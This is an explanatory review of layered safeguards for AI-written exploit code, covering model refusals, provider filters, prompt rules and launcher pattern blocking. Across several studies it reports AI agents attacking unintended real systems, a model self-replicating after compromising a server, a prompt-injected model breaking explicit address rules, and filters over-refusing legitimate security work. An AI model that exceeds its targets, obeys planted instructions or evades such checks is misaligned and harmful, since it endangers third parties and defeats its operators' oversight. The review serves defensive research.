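# Defence in depth for AI-generated exploit code: model refusals and launch-time pattern blocking

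## What are the two layers, and what are they meant to stop?

An exploit is code or input that takes advantage of a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do something the software should forbid. Security teams have long written exploits against their own systems to learn which flaws matter, and language models can now do much of that writing. Tools built for this purpose usually have two parts. The generator, which consists of a language model and its instructions, writes the exploit code. The launcher, a separate program, receives the code and decides whether to run it against a test target.

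Code that can break into a system can also wreck it or hand it to a stranger, and a builder can guard against this at both points. The safeguard at the generator is refusal: the model, or a filter that its provider runs, declines to produce the code. The safeguard at the launcher is pattern blocking: the program compares the code's text or structure with written rules and stops whatever matches. Both layers cover the same short list of dangerous payloads, so that code which slips past the model still has to get past the rules. (The payload is the part of an exploit that acts once the exploit has triggered the vulnerability.)

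### Why defenders have models write exploits

A warning from a code scanner is fairly weak evidence of a vulnerability. *Why Codex Security Doesn't Include a SAST Report* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that a scanner can trace untrusted input through a program to a sensitive operation, but usually cannot tell whether the checks along the way work. It gives the example of a web application that compares a redirect address with an approved pattern and then decodes the address. Detecting the check does not establish whether it still constrains the decoded address. The most direct way to find out is to run a working exploit, or proof of concept. OpenAI's tool does this in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what running code can reach.

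The same exploit can then test the repair. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a check in which the exploit must work on the original program, fail after the patch, and work again once the researchers remove the patch. The last step matters because an exploit can also fail when the test environment is broken. All 23 patches in the trial passed, though the model transcribed the results and the researchers did not re-run the tests. Only 11 of the 23 flaws came from an independent codebase.

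Passing such a check shows only that one exploit no longer works. In *P2Patch*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) had one model agent patch known vulnerabilities and another attack each patched program afresh. Across 101 vulnerabilities in C/C++ and Java projects, the attacker found a different working exploit for the same flaw in 41% of runs, after the patch had blocked the original one. Human maintainers also make this kind of mistake. The plexus-utils library, which many Java projects use, had a flaw that let a malicious archive write files outside the intended folder. The 2016 fix stopped the reported attack but left a neighbouring folder exposed if its name began with the same characters, and the maintainers closed that gap more than nine years later. When Iranmanesh and colleagues required each patch to withstand every exploit found so far, the final patches blocked 84.7%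 of separately prepared attacks, compared with 78.1% for a single attempt by the coding agent Claude Code.

Iranmanesh and colleagues record each test as reproduced, blocked or inconclusive. They count timeouts and failed builds as inconclusive because broken infrastructure could otherwise be mistaken for a successful repair. Launch-time blocking creates the same risk. If a launcher stops an exploit because it matches a rule, and the tool logs that exploit as having failed against the patched program, the patch will appear to work even though the exploit never ran.

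### One request from start to finish

*CVE-Genie* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that takes an entry from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, the public register of known flaws. The pipeline rebuilds the vulnerable software and produces an exploit and a test of that exploit. It succeeded for 428 of 841 entries, at an average cost of $2.77 per entry.

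The running example is CVE-2024-4340, a flaw in sqlparse, a Python library for parsing database queries. Versions before 0.5.0 crash on a heavily nested list. The pipeline downloads the last affected version, the security advisory and the patch, and a model condenses them into a working summary. Other model agents install the old version inside a fresh virtual machine (a simulated computer, separate from the host). The exploit-writing agent, the generator here, then writes a short Python script that builds a nested list and passes it to the library, which crashes.

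Another agent writes a verifier, a script that runs the exploit and prints a secret string, the "flag", only if the expected failure occurs. The first version would have accepted any output containing the name of the error. A critic model identified this flaw, and the revised verifier confirmed that the error came from the library's own file. The whole run took five minutes and cost $0.27.

Two components in this pipeline launch the exploit script. The agent that writes the script tests it through a command tool, and a separate program, the Flag Checker, later runs it together with the verifier. Pattern blocking in such a design would need to cover both components.

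### The three payload classes

The sqlparse exploit does all its harm by crashing the library. Many other flaws let an attacker run commands on the target, and the amount of harm then depends on the payload. Three classes of payload are the concern here.

A download-and-execute payload fetches code from a remote source and runs it immediately. Whoever controls that source can change the code after someone has reviewed the exploit. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) sets out launch-time rules for ordinary programming agents. It links its rule against this technique to the 2021 compromise of Codecov, whose tampered script ran inside its customers' build systems.

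A reverse shell makes the target machine connect out to another computer and accept commands from whoever controls it. As with download-and-execute, someone reading the exploit cannot tell what will eventually happen on the target, because the person at the other end can type any command. A destructive command deletes, overwrites or disables data or systems. This harm is visible in the exploit's text, but it may be impossible to undo.

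Proving that a flaw is exploitable rarely takes any of these. To show that an attacker can run commands on the target, it is enough to run a harmless one, such as a command that prints a random string chosen for the test or creates an empty file with an agreed name. If the string or file appears, the attacker could have run a harmful command instead, so actually running one adds no information.

Official rules for security researchers already work this way. CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote for federal agencies, allows exploits only as far as a researcher needs them to confirm a flaw. Researchers may not use them to gain persistent command-line access, should make every effort to avoid destroying data, and must stop testing once they have established that the flaw exists. The *Vulnerability disclosure policy*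 in force at get.gov, a US government site, sets the same limit on exploits. These rules govern outsiders probing live systems, where a mistake does more harm than in a laboratory, but the same standard of proof applies in both settings.

There are exceptions, because sometimes a test has to perform the forbidden act to demonstrate the flaw. Ullah and colleagues reproduced CVE-2024-5129, a missing permission check in the lunary software that let people delete datasets without logging in. Their verifier plants a dataset, runs the exploit, and confirms that the dataset has gone. This deletion is harmless, but a blunt rule against deletion could stop the test and raise the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless cases that a layer stops). The sqlparse crash is also a borderline case, since crashing a program is one way of disabling it.

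### Three threat cases

Dangerous code can reach the launcher for quite different reasons, and the value of each layer depends heavily on who controls the launcher.

When the model errs, nobody intends harm. The generator writes a payload more dangerous than the task requires, or aims reasonable code at the wrong machine. The defender running the tool controls the launcher, so both layers can operate. XBOW's *Engineering the Impossible*, a 2026 post by a company that sells autonomous security testing, recounts three such incidents that Anthropic disclosed. Claude models in misconfigured hacking exercises reached the open internet and compromised the production systems of three organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The basic error was attacking the wrong targets, which a list of forbidden payloads does not directly address.

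The misled model has read text in which an outsider planted instructions. Exploit writers read a lot of text by strangers. CVE-Genie, for example, collects the pages that a CVE entry links to and reads the project's own files. The defender still controls the launcher, but the outsider now has some influence over the generator and may want one of the three payloads, such as a reverse shell, which would give the outsider control of the defender's test machine. Builders do not always design for this case. Iranmanesh and colleagues treat the code repositories in their experiments as trusted and do not claim that their prototype protects the host computer from a malicious one.

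The harmful user gives the instructions and wants code for an attack. If the tool runs on that person's own computer, the user also controls the launcher, and can disable its rules or run the code some other way. Pattern blocking then gives very little protection, and the defence depends almost entirely on the model's refusal. A hosted service is somewhat safer because the operator controls the launcher, but a user who can read the generated code can still copy it. Yet for all this reliance on refusal, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) found that existing cybersecurity benchmarks for AI agents mostly measured how well the agents attack and neglected when they should refuse. They proposed criteria for deciding when an agent should refuse.

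### Defence in depth

Defence in depth means arranging several safeguards on the assumption that any of them may fail. *Defense in Depth*, a short history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, traces the idea to the deep trench systems of the First World War. The phrase apparently entered nuclear work in 1958 at Hanford, a plutonium production site, and in 1965 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission applied it to civilian reactors. In *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency describe five levels: preventing abnormal operation, detecting failures, controlling accidents, managing severe accidents, and responding to emergencies outside the plant. Each level is needed if the one before it fails. The advisers call the independence of the levels "a key element" and add that having several levels does not justify running a plant with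 one of them missing. In their terms, model refusals and launch-time pattern blocking are both prevention, and something else, such as a sandbox, has to limit the damage.

### Two real designs

*CVEHunt*, an open-source pipeline by the developer pierce403, takes a CVE number, obtains the vulnerable and patched releases of a package, and generates a script to test both. Its workflow borrows from systems like MOAK ("Mother of All KEVs", where KEV stands for known exploited vulnerability). According to Resilient Cyber's *Exploited in Minutes*, MOAK has exploited hundreds of these vulnerabilities given only the CVE number. CVEHunt is meant for defence, and a run gets a full score only if the exploit works on the vulnerable version and the candidate patch is shown to stop it.

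CVEHunt's main restraints limit which machines the generated code can reach. The generated scripts contain two fixed addresses, both on the local machine, and no environment setting overrides them. A check rejects any generated code that would contact another machine. The test copies run in Docker containers, isolated environments that share the host's operating-system kernel, and they accept connections only from the local machine. pierce403 considers containers insufficient for flaws in the kernel or in containers themselves. Those flaws call for disposable virtual machines, which the project had not yet implemented.

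The rule about destinations covers two of the payload classes without having to recognise either, because a reverse shell to an outsider and code fetched from elsewhere both need another machine. A destructive command needs no network connection, and pierce403 describes no rule against such commands, so the container is left to limit the damage. pierce403 also describes no instruction telling the model to refuse particular payloads, so any refusal would have to come from whichever commercial or open model the user plugs in. CVEHunt therefore has a launcher layer and a container behind it, but no generator layer of its own.

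Al-Sinani and Mitchell (2025), in *PenTest2.0*, built something closer to the pair. Their tool starts with an ordinary user account on a Linux machine and tries to gain root (full administrative control). At each turn, the model (GPT-4o-mini in their prototype) proposes one command, and the program runs it on the target and adds the output to the next prompt. The proof of success is a harmless marker of the kind described above, the output of a command that reports the current user's identity.

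The instructions to the model forbid "dangerous or destructive commands" and list examples, including commands that back up or crawl through the entire system. Al-Sinani and Mitchell did not trust the model to obey, so the launcher also keeps its own blacklist, cancels any command that matches an entry exactly or by pattern, and moves on to the next turn. A person must then approve each remaining command, which the tool displays with the model's stated reason. This approval is a third safeguard against a model that errs or has been misled, but not against a harmful user, who would be the one approving the commands.

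PenTest2.0 thus guards against destructive commands in both its prompt and its blacklist. The examples Al-Sinani and Mitchell give for each are all destructive or resource-hungry commands, and none involve reverse shells or download-and-execute. The two sets of examples also overlap heavily, which is a reason to doubt that the layers would fail independently. Al-Sinani and Mitchell tested the tool against a virtual machine, but it takes the target's address from a configuration file, and they describe no check like CVEHunt's to keep it on the local machine.

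No published system appears to combine a generator instructed to refuse all three payload classes with a launcher that blocks the same three by pattern. PenTest2.0 comes closest, and a few other tools have parts of the arrangement. XBOW tells its agents to stay within the agreed targets, has an independent model review every action, and routes traffic through a proxy that blocks unlisted domains, so its hard limits mostly restrict where traffic can go. The security-testing tool documented in *Safety rails* aborts commands that name hosts on a deny list but only logs a warning about other out-of-scope hosts. Arvo AI's *Command safety* describes written rules that catch reverse shells, among other things, before an LLM judge (a language model asked whether an action is safe to run) checks the command, but Arvo AI does not present its agent as an exploit writer. Any estimate of how well the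 two layers work together therefore has to combine refusal rates from some systems with blocking rates from others.

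## How do models refuse to write attack code, and how often do they?

A request for exploit code can be refused in three ways. The model may decline because it was trained to, or because the tool's operator instructed it to in the system prompt, which is text placed before every request. A separate filter run by the provider may also stop the exchange, regardless of what the model would have written. Different people control these mechanisms, and they fail for different reasons, but published refusal rates often combine them.

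### Training, prompt rules and filters

Refusal training rewards a model for declining some requests and answering others. *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) describes a full recipe for a coding model. The recipe starts with about 24,000 prompts asking for help with malicious activity, plus harder versions that disguise the intent. In the first stage, called rule learning, a model is given written safety rules and answers the prompts. It has to analyse what the user wants, then either refuse or help with whatever part is safe. Automatic checkers throw out the bad answers. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the remaining answers with only a short reminder of the rules, so that it learns to recall them itself.

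The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and the checkers give each answer a reward, usually 0 or 1. The training algorithm then scores each answer as $(r_i - \text{mean}) / \text{std}$, where $r_i$ is the answer's reward and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all the answers to that prompt. If the model writes eight answers to a request for ransomware, and two are refusals that earn 1 while the other six earn 0, the refusals score about +1.7 and the others about −0.6, so training makes refusal more likely. If all eight are refusals, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

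The obvious danger is a model that refuses everything. Liu and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they rewarded the model for secure code, because a refusal with no code in it has no vulnerabilities. They cut the reward for such refusals to 0.8 and added basic security questions on which a refusal earned nothing.

Whoever holds the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, can change this kind of refusal. The provider holds them for a commercial model, but anyone can download an open-weight model and change its refusals with suitable hardware. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) points out that further training can remove such a model's safety training.

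An operator can add rules to the system prompt without access to the model's weights. The operator writes them once, and the tool sends them to the model with the request and the session history each time the model generates code or a command. PenTest2.0's ban on destructive commands is one such rule. Updating it takes minutes, but nothing outside the model checks that the output follows it.

A provider's filter is a classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories. It checks the request along with the earlier conversation, and if it detects a forbidden use, the provider returns an error instead of an answer. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that once a session with Anthropic's Claude contained material the filter classified as a violation, even a simple follow-up message could fail, and security researchers had to start over. Only the provider can change the filter, though a customer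 can apply for a more lenient setting.

*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives an example in which either a filter or the model can refuse. A user asks for a proof-of-concept exploit for a published flaw in React Server Components, a widely used web technology. If the user has ordinary GPT-5.5 access, the filter may show a notice that the chat was flagged for possible cybersecurity risk. Otherwise, the model declines to write the exploit and offers a version scanner or detection rules instead. A tool that expects code should handle these outcomes differently, because the first is an error message and the second is a fluent answer that contains no exploit.

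A defender who builds on a commercial model has full control over only one of the three, the system prompt. A harmful user who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware controls the weights and the prompt, and faces no provider's filter. The defence against harmful users relies heavily on refusal, so it depends on commercial providers, and it holds only as long as their models are much more useful for attacks than the ones people can download.

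### Thirteen benchmarks and no common rate

Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, reviewed thirteen public collections of prompts that ask for malicious code, ranging in size from 100 prompts to 12,662. Most send the model one written request and evaluate its one reply. One splits a malicious goal across several turns, two place the model inside a coding agent, and one tests whether a hosted service will run harmful code. The collections cover trojans, backdoors, ransomware and data theft well, but include little on firmware exploits or attacks on software supply chains.

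None of the thirteen directly tests the three payload classes, but some of the categories come close. MalwareBench's six domains, for example, include "download-and-propagation" and "system destruction". On average, 29 models refused its 320 plain requests 60.93% of the time, and rewording the requests to get past safety training lowered that figure to 39.92%. RedCode, which tests coding agents, found that agents rejected risky operating-system operations more readily than they rejected buggy code, which is mildly encouraging for destructive commands.

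The best-known older figure comes from RMCBench (2024), the first benchmark built specifically to measure resistance to requests for malicious code. Eleven models, including GPT-4, refused an average of 28.71% of its 473 prompts. They refused 40.36% of requests that described the malicious program in words, but only 11.52% of those that supplied existing code to work on. Exploit pipelines usually have the model revise its own script until it works, which looks more like the second kind of request. These models are old, so the results should not be used to estimate refusal rates for current ones.

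The collections also define refusal differently. In some, the creators labelled the prompts themselves. In others, an LLM judge reads the answer and decides, or a program runs the generated code and records what happens. On the text prompts of JAWS-Bench, coding agents accepted 61% of the attacks on average, but only 27% of the attacks ran from start to finish, so the safeguard's measured failure rate depends heavily on whether one counts refusals or working malware.

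LLM judges add errors of their own. MalwareBench found that GPT-4o's verdicts agreed with those of human experts about 80% of the time, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini's about 67%. Young and Moody found that none of the thirteen collections reports how often independent labellers agreed on its refusal labels, so the size of this error is usually unknown.

Refusal rates also depend on the mix of prompts, because models treat a request to explain how a keylogger works very differently from a request to write one. In Young and Moody's unpublished benchmark, thirteen coding models refused nearly all the requests for explanations and complied much more often when asked for the matching code. The gap in refusal rates ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across models. A model will therefore look safer on a benchmark with more explanation prompts. For these reasons, Young and Moody decline to pool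 the rates, and a builder should be just as reluctant to use any one of them in a calculation about an exploit-writing tool.

### Refusal rates in 2026

Two studies from 2026 are more relevant here because the researchers asked models to carry out real exploitation and counted the refusals.

*MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents two hours to find a vulnerability in one of 13 Android applications and submit a working exploit. Depending on the setting, the agent either writes a malicious app for the victim's phone or attacks the application's server from an ordinary user account. The evaluator replays each exploit against a fresh copy of the application, and hidden checks test whether it broke a security property, for example by changing another user's data.

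Anthropic's filter interrupted 24 of 96 runs with Claude Opus 4.8 (25.0%) and 42 of 99 with Claude Opus 5 (42.4%), even though both were used with Anthropic's verified access for security work. Zhang and colleagues saw no refusals from GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6-Sol or the open-weight GLM-5.2. They had transcripts for only 471 of the 500 runs and found the blocks by searching for the exact error message, so they may have missed some refusals.

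In total there were 86 blocked turns in 66 runs. In 51 of those runs the block was the last thing that happened, and in the others the agent carried on. Eleven of the 66 runs still produced a successful exploit, because the agent had either saved it before the block or continued afterwards. That is a success rate of 17%. The other 134 runs with the two Claude models succeeded 28% of the time, going by the same study's counts, so the blocks were associated with fewer successes but nowhere near none. (This comparison is rough, since the blocks may have fallen on harder or more suspicious tasks.)

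When an agent writes files as it works, a filter can cut off the conversation after the dangerous file already exists. The launcher should therefore check whatever is on disk, including the output of runs that ended in a refusal.

The filter's block rate also varied by task. When the agent had only the packaged app and no source code, 34.6% of Opus 4.8's malicious-app runs met a block, but only 4.3% of its server-attack runs did. For Opus 5, the rates were similar, at 46.2% and 43.5%. A builder who had measured Opus 4.8's refusals on one type of exploit would have badly misjudged the rate for the other, and would have been wrong again after upgrading to Opus 5.

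Air and colleagues asked agents to break into a vulnerable web server, take its login credentials, and install a working copy of a language model on the compromised machine. With the open-weight Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, they then repeated the experiment from the compromised machine against a new target, and then once more. Although the agent ran on a copy of the same model at every stage, its refusal rate was 62% at the first stage, 0% at the second, and 78% at the third.

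The refusal rate across all three stages is 61%, which describes the first stage well but not the second. Air and colleagues do not isolate the cause of the difference between stages. They tested 22 wordings of the prompt and report that refusals were inconsistent and depended on how the prompt described the purpose of the work. In the second stage, where the model did not refuse at all, the agent gained full control of the target in 94% of runs. The researchers had switched off the agent software's own approval step for commands.

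The table puts the two studies side by side.

| Model | Task | Runs with a refusal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Break in and copy a model | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | Break in and copy a model | 46 of 82 | 56% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Break in and copy a model | 11 of 59 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, first stage | Break in and copy a model | 77 of 124 | 62% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, second stage | Break in and copy a model | 0 of 114 | 0% |
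| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, third stage | Break in and copy a model | 327 of 421 | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Exploit an Android application | 24 of 96 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Exploit an Android application | 42 of 99 | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | Exploit an Android application | 0 of 86 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | Exploit an Android application | 0 of 91 | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | Exploit an Android application | 0 of 99 | 0% |

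OpenAI's model refused more often than Anthropic's in the self-replication study, but only Anthropic's models refused in the study of attacks on Android applications. The models, tasks, access levels and counting methods all differ, so this doesn't show that either provider changed its policy, but it makes general claims such as "this provider's models refuse exploit requests" pretty hard to defend. Within the self-replication study, refusal rates rose with each OpenAI release (6% for GPT-5, 33% for GPT-5.1, 56% for GPT-5.4), while Anthropic's went from 0% for Opus 4 to 14% for Opus 4.5 and then 10% for Opus 4.6.

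### How well do rules in the prompt work?

*SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on RedCode to measure how much refusal a tool builder can add through the system prompt, which is the part the builder controls. A language model read known attacks, extracted concrete warning signs such as command patterns and file paths, and condensed them into a document of at most 10,000 characters. A variant starts from transcripts in which an unprotected agent complied with an attack. In both versions, the document goes into the system prompt before the session begins and stays there.

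With one document covering all the attack classes, the average refusal rate for harmful commands rose from 11.5% to 28.1%, and the attack success rate fell from 67.4% to 43.6%. With a separate document for each class, refusals reached 48.6% and attack success fell to 14.5%. The separate documents work only if the operator knows in advance which class of attack to expect. That is unrealistic for a general coding assistant, but fairly close to the situation of a tool that guards against three payload classes. Wu and colleagues also found that, within the same length limit, pasting together the documents for a group of related classes led to a lower attack success rate (26.5%) than having a model merge them into one policy (36.2%), apparently because merging discarded specific rules.

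The refusal rate was a poor guide to how well the rules protected against attacks. With the broad rules document built from recorded failures, GPT-oss-120B refused only 0.1% of harmful commands, but 92.5% of its attempts failed to complete the attack. Judged by failed attempts, the rules appeared to work better on this model than on any of the other five. A launcher behind such a model would still receive plenty of dangerous code, though most of it would not work.

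Rewording the requests made the rules less effective. Under one set of reworded attacks, the refusal rate for harmful commands fell from 28.1% to 20.7% with the broad document and from 48.6% to 29.3% with the narrow ones. Wu and colleagues had not tuned these attacks against the documents, so an attacker who adapted to the safeguards would presumably do better.

Under the SkillShield documents, the model must refuse a harmful request outright and must not substitute a safe version, on the reasoning that a sanitised attack still demonstrates a dangerous capability. This rule would not suit an exploit-writing tool, because a defender testing a patch wants a working exploit with a harmless marker in place of the reverse shell. Rules for such a tool have to separate the payload from the exploit, and SkillShield's results don't show how well models would follow them.

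In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) built a concert-listings assistant whose only tool fetches web addresses, then tried to make it fetch private pages on its own server. Without any special rules, direct requests in the chat worked at least some of the time against five of the seven models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 resisted every attempt. When the researchers added a list of permitted addresses to the system prompt and told the model to refuse all others, no direct request succeeded against any model.

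The indirect attack hid the instruction in a concert review, which the assistant read when an innocent user asked about the event. The rules gave inconsistent results. GPT-oss-120B went from 5 successful attacks in 10 without the rules to none with them, but Llama 3.3 went from 6 in 10 to 10 in 10. The other five models resisted with or without the rules. The researchers also changed the planted text to target the rules, so the rules did not necessarily make Llama more vulnerable. Each model's ten trials also took place within one conversation, so they are not independent.

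Still, one such model is enough to show that a misled generator can break an explicit rule. The model could see the list of permitted addresses, yet it fetched a forbidden page every time. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that prompt rules are a guardrail and that the application's own code has to enforce the real boundary. They tested fetching pages, not writing exploits, but a model that writes exploits after reading strangers' advisories and repositories is in much the same position.

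### The same code serves tester and attacker

A higher refusal rate is often no better for exploit code, because defenders need some of the same code as attackers. An exploit that confirms a patch works is the same code an attacker would run against everyone who has not yet patched. Security people call such work dual-use. The request may not reveal which use is intended, and a harmful user can claim to be a tester.

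For MobileCybench, Zhang and colleagues ran the agents only against their own copies of open-source applications, and they reported the 23 new vulnerabilities they found to the maintainers. If verified access is meant to allow this kind of research, the 66 interrupted runs were mostly false alarms. The same interruptions would count as successes for the filter if the user had been a criminal.

Some false alarms involve no attack at all. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude Code for interesting patterns in the configuration options for git hooks, scripts that run automatically during version control. The filter blocked the question as "violative cyber content". PiunikaWeb collected similar complaints in the same month, including one from Tim Becker, who tried to resume several exploit-development sessions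 and got the same error each time. These are individual complaints, so they can't be used to estimate the overall false-alarm rate.

Anthropic's classifier blocks some harmless and low-risk dual-use requests as a precaution, which Anthropic calls a "safety margin" around harmful requests. A wider margin blocks more dangerous requests but also more legitimate work. Anthropic made the margin wider for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. Reducing both missed dangerous requests and wrongly blocked legitimate ones requires a more accurate classifier or knowing who is asking.

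SkillShield's best false-alarm rates are much lower, but they were measured only on ordinary software-engineering tasks. The documents extracted from known attacks caused refusals on only 0.11–0.14% of 731 harmless tasks. The documents built from recorded failures were less reliable, and one of them led Qwen3-Coder-Next to refuse 16.3% of the tasks, because its broader warning signs also appear in innocent work. A rule against reverse shells will rarely interfere with someone fixing a date format, so the low rates are of little use for estimating how often the same rule would stop a penetration tester.

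### Verified access

Providers have responded by varying access according to who the user is. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot in February, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, that gives vetted defenders fuller use of its models' security abilities. By May the programme had three levels. Ordinary users of GPT-5.5 get the standard safeguards. Verified defenders get fewer classifier refusals and can use the model to find vulnerabilities, analyse malware and check patches. The third level, in limited preview, is a separate model called GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised penetration testing and similar work.

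The second level relaxes the filter, and the third also changes the training. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive about security tasks and did not expect this first version to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. Applicants for the most permissive models face stronger identity checks, and since June 2026 individual members have had to protect their accounts against phishing. The phishing requirement makes sense because anyone who stole an account would gain its permissions.

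The React example shows how much the account matters. At the second level, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit it had refused to write for an ordinary user, along with a vulnerable server to try it on. The next request was to run the exploit against a live website and execute a command that only reports the operating system. The second level refused, while GPT-5.5-Cyber built the workflow and tested it locally. The command was the kind of harmless proof a careful tester uses, so the two levels differed over the target. OpenAI's description of what stays blocked for verified defenders likewise lists activities such as credential theft, persistence, malware deployment and attacks on third-party systems. It does not say whether a reverse shell is acceptable in an exploit aimed at a test machine.

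An earlier version of Anthropic's help page separates prohibited uses, which have almost no defensive purpose, from high-risk dual uses. Prohibited uses include ransomware development and mass data theft, and users cannot get those blocks lifted through the ordinary application. High-risk dual uses include exploiting vulnerabilities and building offensive security tools. The filter blocks these by default too, but approved professionals can get access through the Cyber Verification Program. The default block therefore covers an ordinary customer's exploit generator, even if every payload it writes is harmless.

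The programme had a single level of access until October 2026, when Anthropic introduced three tiers, starting with Claude Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The programme is open to paying customers, who don't need it for everyday secure programming. Applicants describe their security work and attest to the security controls their chosen tier requires. Independent researchers and bug-bounty hunters can apply, but Anthropic currently offers individuals only the Defense tier.

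Verifying customers reduces false alarms but removes some of the protection that refusals provided. Once the filter is relaxed for a defender's account, it is also relaxed when the generator makes a mistake or is misled by a planted instruction, because the provider has vetted the customer and not the text the model is reading. The builders most likely to run an exploit-writing tool are also most likely to hold such an account, so they should measure the miss rate on the account they will use. The MobileCybench rates for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from the old single-level programme and may not carry over to the new tiers.

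## How does a launcher recognise dangerous code, and how much does it miss?

A defender with a verified account gets fewer refusals, so more of the generator's dangerous code will reach the launcher. Launchers that block by pattern mostly follow the same steps. They intercept the code before it runs, rewrite it into a standard form, parse it, compare it with rules, combine the matches into a score, decide whether to block it, and log the decision.

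*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from PurpCode's) describes all of these steps in enough detail to follow a command through them. The CARE system checks single commands that a model agent is about to send to the shell, the program that reads and runs typed commands on Linux.

### Intercepting the code

The check has to cover every route by which generated code can run, and CVE-Genie's pipeline, for example, has two. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* uses hooks, which are small programs that a coding tool runs at fixed moments. In Claude Code, one hook scans a file's contents before the agent writes it, and another scans each shell command before it runs. In the Cursor editor, if the command hook itself breaks, the command does not run. After an agent finishes a piece of delegated work, another scan checks the lines it added, and the tool will not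 close that phase of the project until the scan finds nothing.

CARE receives only the command, the working folder, the user's home folder, and enough file information to work out where a path really leads. It does not receive the user's request, the conversation or the model's reasoning. Instructions planted in a web page can therefore affect the generator's output, but not how CARE's rules match text. The drawback is that CARE cannot take a command's purpose into account.

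### Why the raw text can mislead

Before the shell runs a command, it replaces variables with their values, decodes escaped characters and joins quoted fragments. A filter that searches the raw text checks it before these changes, so it can miss a dangerous command whose name never appears there in one piece. It can also flag a harmless script that only prints the name of a dangerous command in a message.

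Liu and colleagues cite CVE-2025-66032, a vulnerability in which Claude Code's check for harmless read-only commands interpreted some text differently from the shell. Exploiting it reliably required untrusted text in the model's context, which an exploit writer usually has.

Normalisation narrows the gap by rewriting the text into the form the shell would arrive at, without running any of it. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a layer that checks agents' actions and includes nine such rewriting steps. It applies its rules to every version it produces and acts on the most severe verdict, so the rewriting can add detections but never remove one. When Yang switched the normaliser off, the miss rate on 630 test actions, about 95 of them deliberately disguised, rose from 6.4% to 15.7%. On another set of 300 actions, few of them disguised, the normaliser made no difference.

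CARE also normalises each command and keeps the original text alongside the normalised version. On 250 disguised dangerous commands, its rules caught 91.6%, whereas a plain text filter with 22 rules caught 39.2%. CARE's rate ranged from 84% to 98% across the five families of disguise. But Liu and colleagues fixed those families in advance, so the test doesn't show how CARE would fare against an adaptive attacker, who changes the attack in response to the safeguards.

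### Parsing, and what to do when it fails

Parsing turns a command into a tree that shows which program will run, with which arguments, where its output goes, and which commands are nested inside others. It also lets a launcher separate commands that are joined together. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, the coding agent Codex splits simple chains of commands when deciding what may run outside its sandbox. It checks each part and applies the strictest decision to the whole chain, so permission for a harmless command does not extend to a deletion chained to it. The code editor Zed also checks each part of a chain, according to Zed's *Tool Permissions*.

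Codex applies its rules to a script as if it were one command when the script uses more advanced features, such as redirected output or loops. A rule for one command won't match an entire script, which makes this approach cautious for rules that grant permission but less cautious for rules that forbid a command. The outcome then depends on what Codex does with commands that match no rule.

A parser can also fail outright on a command that the shell may still run. The launcher should block any command it can't parse, because otherwise any text that makes the parser fail would also bypass the rules. Disguised attacks are more likely than ordinary commands to cause these failures.

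CARE applies a narrower version of this principle. It blocks a command it cannot parse only if the text contains a high-risk word. In one test of 65 dangerous commands, the parser failed on 11%, or about seven. Liu and colleagues describe these as blocked, but that is hard to reconcile with the reported detection rate of 89%, the rate expected if CARE had blocked none of the seven. When the researchers wrapped the same commands for two other shells, the parse errors disappeared and CARE caught all 65. A launcher that blocked every parse failure would avoid this doubt. In an exploit-writing tool, this would probably cause little disruption, because the generator can rewrite the command in a plainer form.

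AgentTrust sends an action to review by a person or a second policy if the checking program hits an error or its optional LLM judge is unreachable. Yang wrote regression tests for this. If the check works and no rule matches, AgentTrust allows the action by default, though an operator can change the default to review. Allowing makes sense for ordinary programming, where most commands are harmless, but it lets an attack nobody anticipated run without a warning. Review seems the better default for a tool that routinely writes exploits.

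### Where the rules come from

*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* ties each rule in its blocklist to a past incident or a known class of incident. Besides the Codecov rule against download-and-execute, it links a rule against starting detached background processes to the 2021 compromise of the JavaScript package ua-parser-js. It links rules against writing to locations from which a system automatically starts programs to the 2024 xz-utils backdoor. For several other rules, such as those protecting git's settings, it names only a type of attack.

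Basing each rule on a past attack makes the rule easier to review, because anyone who wants to delete it can see what it was for. It also limits the list to attacks that have already happened. Of the three payload classes, the published list covers download-and-execute but has no rule for reverse shells or destructive commands. All 20 test strings triggered the intended rules, but the developer had written the strings to match. According to the same paper, this result confirms that the rules work as written but does not show how they would perform in the field.

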